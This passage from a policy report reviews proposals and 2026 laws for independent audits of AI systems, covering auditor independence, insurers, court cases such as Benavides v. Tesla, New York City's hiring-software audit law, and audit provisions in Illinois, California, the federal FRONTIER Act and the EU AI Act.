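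They estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, while the higher levels could cost several million dollars a year. A frontier developer could easily afford this, but a small maker of medical devices might not, so the costs matter more if other industries copy the scheme.

Brundage et al. would also audit the whole company instead of one product. A company may have dozens of versions of a model, and an auditor who examines only the best-protected one can reach a finding that is correct but misleading about the company. Changes to the surrounding software can matter as much as changes to the model. For example, if a developer gives an approved chatbot access to new tools, the chatbot may be able to do harm that the auditor never tested for.

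For the same reason, a yearly audit like the one in IAAIS could be out of date within weeks. Brundage et al. suggest reviewing slow-moving matters such as management once or twice a year, examining new releases and serious incidents as they happen, and monitoring the system's behaviour automatically in between. A certificate would lapse or be downgraded if the conditions behind it changed. They concede that nobody has agreed how large a change must be to count, a question Falco et al. also left open about model drift.

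Their treatment of payment is less complete. They say that an auditor's fee must not depend on the result, but recognise that an auditor may still go easy on a company to win its future business. They call for progress on other ways to pay auditors by the end of 2026, yet they require a payer other than the audited company only at AAL-3 and above. They also want audit firms not to depend heavily on one client, and note that some existing rules set the threshold at 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. Such a limit would not have caught the problem at Enron, which paid Andersen $52 million in 2000, less than 1% of the more than $8 billion Andersen earned worldwide that year. The money presumably mattered much more to the partners who handled the account.

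Brundage et al. propose supervising the auditors with an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. It would be a non-profit with government-approved standards, and it could inspect audits, fine auditors and revoke their accreditation. Many of its board members would come from outside both AI and auditing, to make it harder for either industry to capture. The PCAOB's results suggest that such a body would not guarantee good audits. But PCAOB inspections are the only reason the public knows how often financial audits fall short, and nobody has a comparable figure for AI audits.

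Brundage et al. also worry that auditors could face too much liability. An audit firm is usually much smaller than the developer it audits, so it might refuse to examine the most dangerous systems for fear that a single lawsuit could ruin it. They suggest limited legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow accepted practice, as long as injured people still have someone to sue.

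### The paper's influence

By June 2026 Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications, had counted about 180 citations of the 2021 paper, but that does not show that later researchers built on IAAIS. *Outsider Oversight* does not cite the paper, and Brundage et al. do not cite it in their main text, though they cite *Outsider Oversight*. All three proposals draw on financial auditing, and the two later ones draw directly on the PCAOB, which is enough to explain why they resemble IAAIS. The later works fill gaps in the 2021 proposal, but were probably not written for that purpose.

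Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, reviewed audits of how the parts of an AI system work together, and how the system works with its surroundings and with other systems. Like Falco et al., they begin with the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. They cite the 2021 paper only for the point that when the people carrying out an audit are not independent, "the auditor effectively becomes the auditee". Falco et al. do not make quite that argument, though their remark about the principal-agent problem comes closest. Davis and colleagues do not use the AAA principles or the idea of yes-or-no audit rules.

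From 4,259 documents, they selected 58 that dealt with this kind of audit. Of these, 65.5% only proposed or conceptualised an audit and did not apply an existing method. More than half named no auditor role, nearly three-quarters took an internal approach, and fewer than 5% referred to an established standard or certification. The review covers one type of audit, and they searched the databases in November 2024, so it leaves out most of the recent work on frontier developers.

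Access was a common obstacle in these audits too. A company that builds a product on another developer's model often cannot inspect that model, and neither can an auditor it hires. Yet only about a quarter of the documents discussed bringing outside suppliers into the audit.

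## Getting companies to accept audits: insurers, courts and government agencies

Companies have little reason to pay for an independent audit unless someone they depend on wants one. Falco and colleagues expect pressure from insurers, who could refuse cover; courts, which could hold careless companies liable; and government agencies, which could reward or require audits. All three have acted on AI since 2021, but there is no sign that the paper prompted them.

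### Insurers

An insurer has to estimate how often a system will cause losses, how large they will be, and who will have to pay. Falco and colleagues call the last of these "attribution risk". In their example, a local garage repairs a self-driving car's flat tyre, but the repair throws off the car's sensors and leads to a crash. The carmaker, the owner and the garage could all blame each other. Falco and colleagues therefore want a "chain of custody", in which everyone who works on the car is insured and accredited to do so. The car's records would help show where the fault began, but only if the car had checked its sensors before and after the repair.

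Insurers would demand a risk assessment and continuous logs before covering a system. Most companies need insurance, so audits would spread without a new law. Insurers could also require a certificate for particular policies, such as cover for a fleet of self-driving cars.

Relying on insurers to get companies to accept audits assumes that insurers want to cover AI, and many have tried to avoid it. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional clauses in January 2026 that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked regulators for permission to offer policies with AI exclusions, although AIG said it had no plans to use them. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the newspaper that insurers could afford a loss of several hundred million dollars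 at one company, but not thousands of losses at once from a single AI provider's mistake. Auditing each customer separately would not remove that risk if they all used the same model.

Insurers can also set prices from past claims. In 2024 the insurer Swiss Re worked with the robotaxi company Waymo to compare claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with those of human drivers. Waymo's cars had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries. An insurer with that much data may not need an auditor to price ordinary crashes. Audits should be more useful for new systems, which have no claims history, and for disasters too rare to appear in past claims.

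A few insurers have begun to sell policies that depend on an outside assessment. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla launched insurance, backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London, that pays out if an AI tool performs worse than it did when Armilla assessed it. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up also launched in 2025, combines a standard for AI agents, an audit against it, and insurance. These policies come closest to what the paper proposed. They may also improve the auditor's incentives, because an insurer that relies on a lenient audit must pay for the resulting losses.

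The market for AI insurance is still small, and insurers may have the least influence over the largest developers, because a company that can pay its own claims does not have to accept an insurer's conditions. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were considering using investors' money to settle claims because insurers would not offer enough cover.

### Courts

In a negligence case, a court asks whether the defendant met the standard of care, the level of caution the law requires. Falco and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that kills a pedestrian its sensors failed to recognise. The court might decide that a careful company would have kept a "guardian driver" in the front seat, ready to take over, and hold this one liable for not doing so. As the technology improves, courts might expect other precautions, such as training the software on up-to-date data.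 If independent audits became normal practice, a court could also treat the lack of one as evidence of carelessness.

A guardian driver may do more to shield the company from liability than to keep pedestrians safe. In 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety driver was not watching the road. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Falco and colleagues recognise this problem, noting that in medicine a doctrine called "competent human intervention" has moved liability from device makers to the professionals who use their devices.

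The largest test so far is *Benavides v. Tesla*. In 2019 a Tesla on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, ran through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, while its driver reached for a dropped phone. The car killed Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In August 2025 a federal jury assigned 67% of the responsibility to the driver and 33% to Tesla. Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal. In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict.

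Crash data was important evidence in the case. According to the Washington Post, the car sent a record of the crash to Tesla within minutes, but Tesla told the plaintiffs that it could not find the record. An expert working for the plaintiffs recovered the data from the car's computer, and Tesla then found a copy on its servers. Tesla's lawyers called the earlier failure to find it a mistake and denied hiding anything. The case supports the paper's call for an audit trail, but the car had already made the record, and the plaintiffs needed a way to get it without depending on the company they were suing.

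The verdict is weaker evidence that courts will push companies to accept audits. The jury found that Autopilot's design was defective and that Tesla had not warned drivers adequately. It did not decide whether Tesla should have hired an auditor, and its verdict does not bind other courts. The verdict came six years after the crash, and Tesla had changed the software many times by then.

Legislators can decide in advance how much an audit should count in court. California's SB 813, a 2026 law on AI auditors, changed on this point as it was drafted. According to the drafts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the first AI version made certification a defence against claims for injury or property damage, which is something like the "liability shield" that the 2021 paper mentions. A later version only required courts to presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, unless the plaintiff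 showed otherwise. Under the final law, an audit that follows a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. This gives companies less reason to seek an audit, but it also makes a superficial one less likely to defeat an injured person's claim.

Falco and colleagues also suggest replacing some lawsuits with a no-fault scheme like workers' compensation, which pays victims without making them prove who was to blame. The victims in Key Largo would not have needed the missing data to be paid, and probably would not have waited six years. Companies might also document their mistakes more openly if they did not fear being sued over them. But companies have less reason to be careful if they pay the same amount either way. Workers' compensation partly solves this by charging many employers more if they have had more claims. An AI scheme could do the same, but companies would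 then have a reason to hide accidents, so an auditor would need to check their records.

### Government agencies

Falco and colleagues want agencies to start with incentives, because regulators are still learning about the risks. Audited companies could receive tax benefits like those given to buyers of low-emission vehicles. Governments could also attach conditions to subsidies, as the United States did in 2009 when it paid for electronic health records only if doctors made "meaningful use" of them.

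Agencies could act faster than legislatures by using powers they already have. Sector regulators can fine companies or shut them down. Falco and colleagues' examples include Britain's Health and Safety Executive and China's State Electricity Regulatory Commission, which China had abolished in 2013.

New York City made independent audits compulsory for one use of AI instead of relying on incentives. Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, covers software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. Employers who use it must commission a yearly audit for racial and gender bias, publish a summary, and tell applicants that the software is being used. Although the law concerns discrimination rather than safety, it is a useful test of whether companies obey an audit mandate.

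Most employers appear not to have published the audits that New York City's law on hiring software requires, or to have decided that the law did not apply to them. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers. They found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The researchers could not tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because it covers only software that largely replaces human judgement or outweighs other factors in the decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs does. An employer with an embarrassing audit result could also decide that the law did not cover its software and leave the audit unpublished.

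The city did little to check whether companies complied. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the responsible department had received only two complaints in two years. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. When the auditors made test calls about hiring software to the city's helpline, three-quarters of the calls did not reach the right department. An audit mandate therefore needs clear rules about who is covered and an agency that checks compliance, even if private auditors do most of the work.

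Regulators can also act without an audit. On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, Fortune reported, after several of them had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said the incident caused no injuries or collisions. It also reported 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles. An auditor who looked only at the average crash rate might have passed the fleet. The state limited its ban to freeways, where the failure had happened, and let the cars continue on city streets. But it could act only after the failure had occurred in public, and an audit might have found the problem beforehand.

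### The audit laws of 2026

Illinois was the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 813 and its companion AB 1405 on 9 September, citing "recent incidents" (Fox-Sowell, 2026, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*). In Congress, the FRONTIER Act, sponsored by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would require audits nationally. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, instead relies on conformity assessment, a check that a product meets legal requirements before it goes on sale.

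| Law | Who must be audited | Against what | Who chooses the auditor | When it begins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations | The duties in the act, including following the developer's own safety framework | The developer | 1 January 2028 |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Nobody | Standards that the state will identify | Whoever wants an audit | Criteria for approved auditors by 1 January 2028, compulsory registration from 1 January 2029 |
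| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Developers above the same computing threshold, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | The developer's own safety framework | The developer | One year after enactment |
| EU AI Act | Makers of high-risk systems, many of whom may assess themselves | The act's requirements for high-risk systems | The maker, from government-approved bodies, where it needs an outside assessor | 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |

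The Illinois law is closest to the 2021 proposal, though it covers general-purpose AI models and not cars or medical devices. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large developer to publish a framework explaining how it handles catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The developer sets its own risk thresholds, so an auditor could find full compliance with a weak framework. The auditor reports whether the company has "substantially complied" and describes any material deviations, which is closer to a financial auditor's opinion than to the yes-or-no rules of IAAIS.

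The developer pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor still has a reason to please the developer, because it hopes to be hired again. The trial in Gujarat addressed this conflict of interest. Illinois will charge large developers fees to cover the cost of administering the act, and it could also have addressed the conflict by assigning auditors and paying them from a similar fund.

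Auditors may see all materials reasonably necessary for their work, but the developer can make them read documents on its premises and restrict their notes. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The state's Attorney General is also entitled only to a redacted version. The developer must explain its redactions, but an official who doubts the explanation cannot use the audit provisions to demand the full text.

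The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is about 0.2% of yearly revenue. It is also roughly the minimum cost that Brundage and colleagues estimate for an AAL-2 audit, so a developer could save money the first time it skipped one. Only the Attorney General can sue under the act. The penalties apply to developers, not to auditors who write false reports.

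California has focused on regulating the auditors. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) sets out a public registry and a way to report misconduct, and the state can remove auditors who break the rules. Auditors may not check their own work or seek a job with the company during the audit. An earlier draft would also have barred them from working for the company for 12 months after the audit. The auditor gives the report to the audited company, and the law does not require anyone to publish it.

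The definition of an audit also narrowed as SB 813 moved through the legislature. An earlier draft covered checks on whether a system met minimum requirements for safety and reliability. The final version covers the internal controls and processes a company needs to comply with state law. These are easier for an auditor to judge but reveal less about whether the system itself is safe.

Virginia has gone less far. The General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026), or HB 797, only orders a study, due by 1 November 2026, of whether a framework for licensed auditors would be feasible. It leaves the commission free to recommend against one. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* (2026) presents HB 797 as a step towards licensing auditors, with a bill possible in early 2027.

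### The federal bill and the European alternative

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would go further than Illinois for the largest companies. For developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, a licensed organisation would assess whether their precautions were adequate, as well as whether they had followed their own rules. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for the frameworks, which would limit how lenient a developer could make its own.

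The bill would also penalise poor reviews. A reviewer would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to lack acceptable protection against catastrophic risk, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. This is a much more direct threat than damage to reputation, though it could lead reviewers to list every conceivable fault to protect themselves. The bill defines protection as acceptable if it is enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, which is also hard to judge. A reviewer would have to estimate the value of benefits such as new medicines and weigh it against the small chance of a disaster.

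In September 2026, OpenAI announced its support for parts of the bill. This was the first time it had backed a federal requirement for outside assessment, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (2026). Companies may also like the bill because it could replace the Illinois audit. The Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte promotes it as a uniform national standard that would prevent a patchwork of state rules. States could still regulate how companies deploy AI, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill.

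The bill's prospects are uncertain. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records its referral to committee on 23 July. None of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee that summer had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

The EU AI Act covers more of the systems that the 2021 paper had in mind, including AI in medical devices, although it leaves most rules for cars to separate vehicle laws. For most of the high-risk uses it lists, such as software for hiring or credit scoring, the maker does its own conformity assessment, which is a first-party audit in the paper's terms. Outside bodies assess some biometric systems and many medical devices. Companies must generally keep the required logs for at least six months. That may be too short for lawsuits, since the plaintiffs in the Key Largo case were still looking for data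 years after the crash.

An amendment in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems until the end of 2027 at the earliest. Some of these duties had been due to begin in August 2026.

### Are auditors ready?

Critics argue that these laws require audits before anyone knows how to do them well. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the audits in a federal framework proposed by OpenAI depend on test methods and measurements that researchers have yet to develop. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says it is "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want. The California Assembly's *AB 1405*, an analysis of an early draft, records a letter from the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, warning that AI auditing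 was still developing and that audits were expensive.

Weak audits could also do harm. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed auditing system might protect AI companies more than people, and cites New York City's hiring law as a mandate too narrow to change much. A company could use a favourable report to reassure customers and juries even if the auditor never tested the most dangerous part of its AI system.

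Supporters reply that waiting also has drawbacks, and that the rules can improve with practice. Even the Center for Democracy and Technology accepts that outside assessors could reduce conflicts of interest and catch risks that a company's own staff miss. The Transparency Coalition, which advised legislators in all three states, argues that auditors risk their reputations, and points out that Arthur Andersen collapsed after approving Enron's accounts. That example is only partly reassuring, because Andersen knew its reputation was at risk and approved the accounts anyway.

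AB 1405 requires auditors to list what they did not assess and any evidence they could not get. This makes it harder to present a narrow audit as complete, at least to readers who see the full report. The FRONTIER Act would require reviewers to plan how to keep their methods up to date, and they could lose their licences if they fell behind the technology.

The timetable is harder to defend. Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but its audits begin on 1 January 2028, the deadline for California to publish its criteria for approved auditors. Registration in California starts a year later. Unless another body agrees on standards for frontier AI before the audits begin, the first auditors in Illinois will largely have to choose their own methods while working for the companies they audit.
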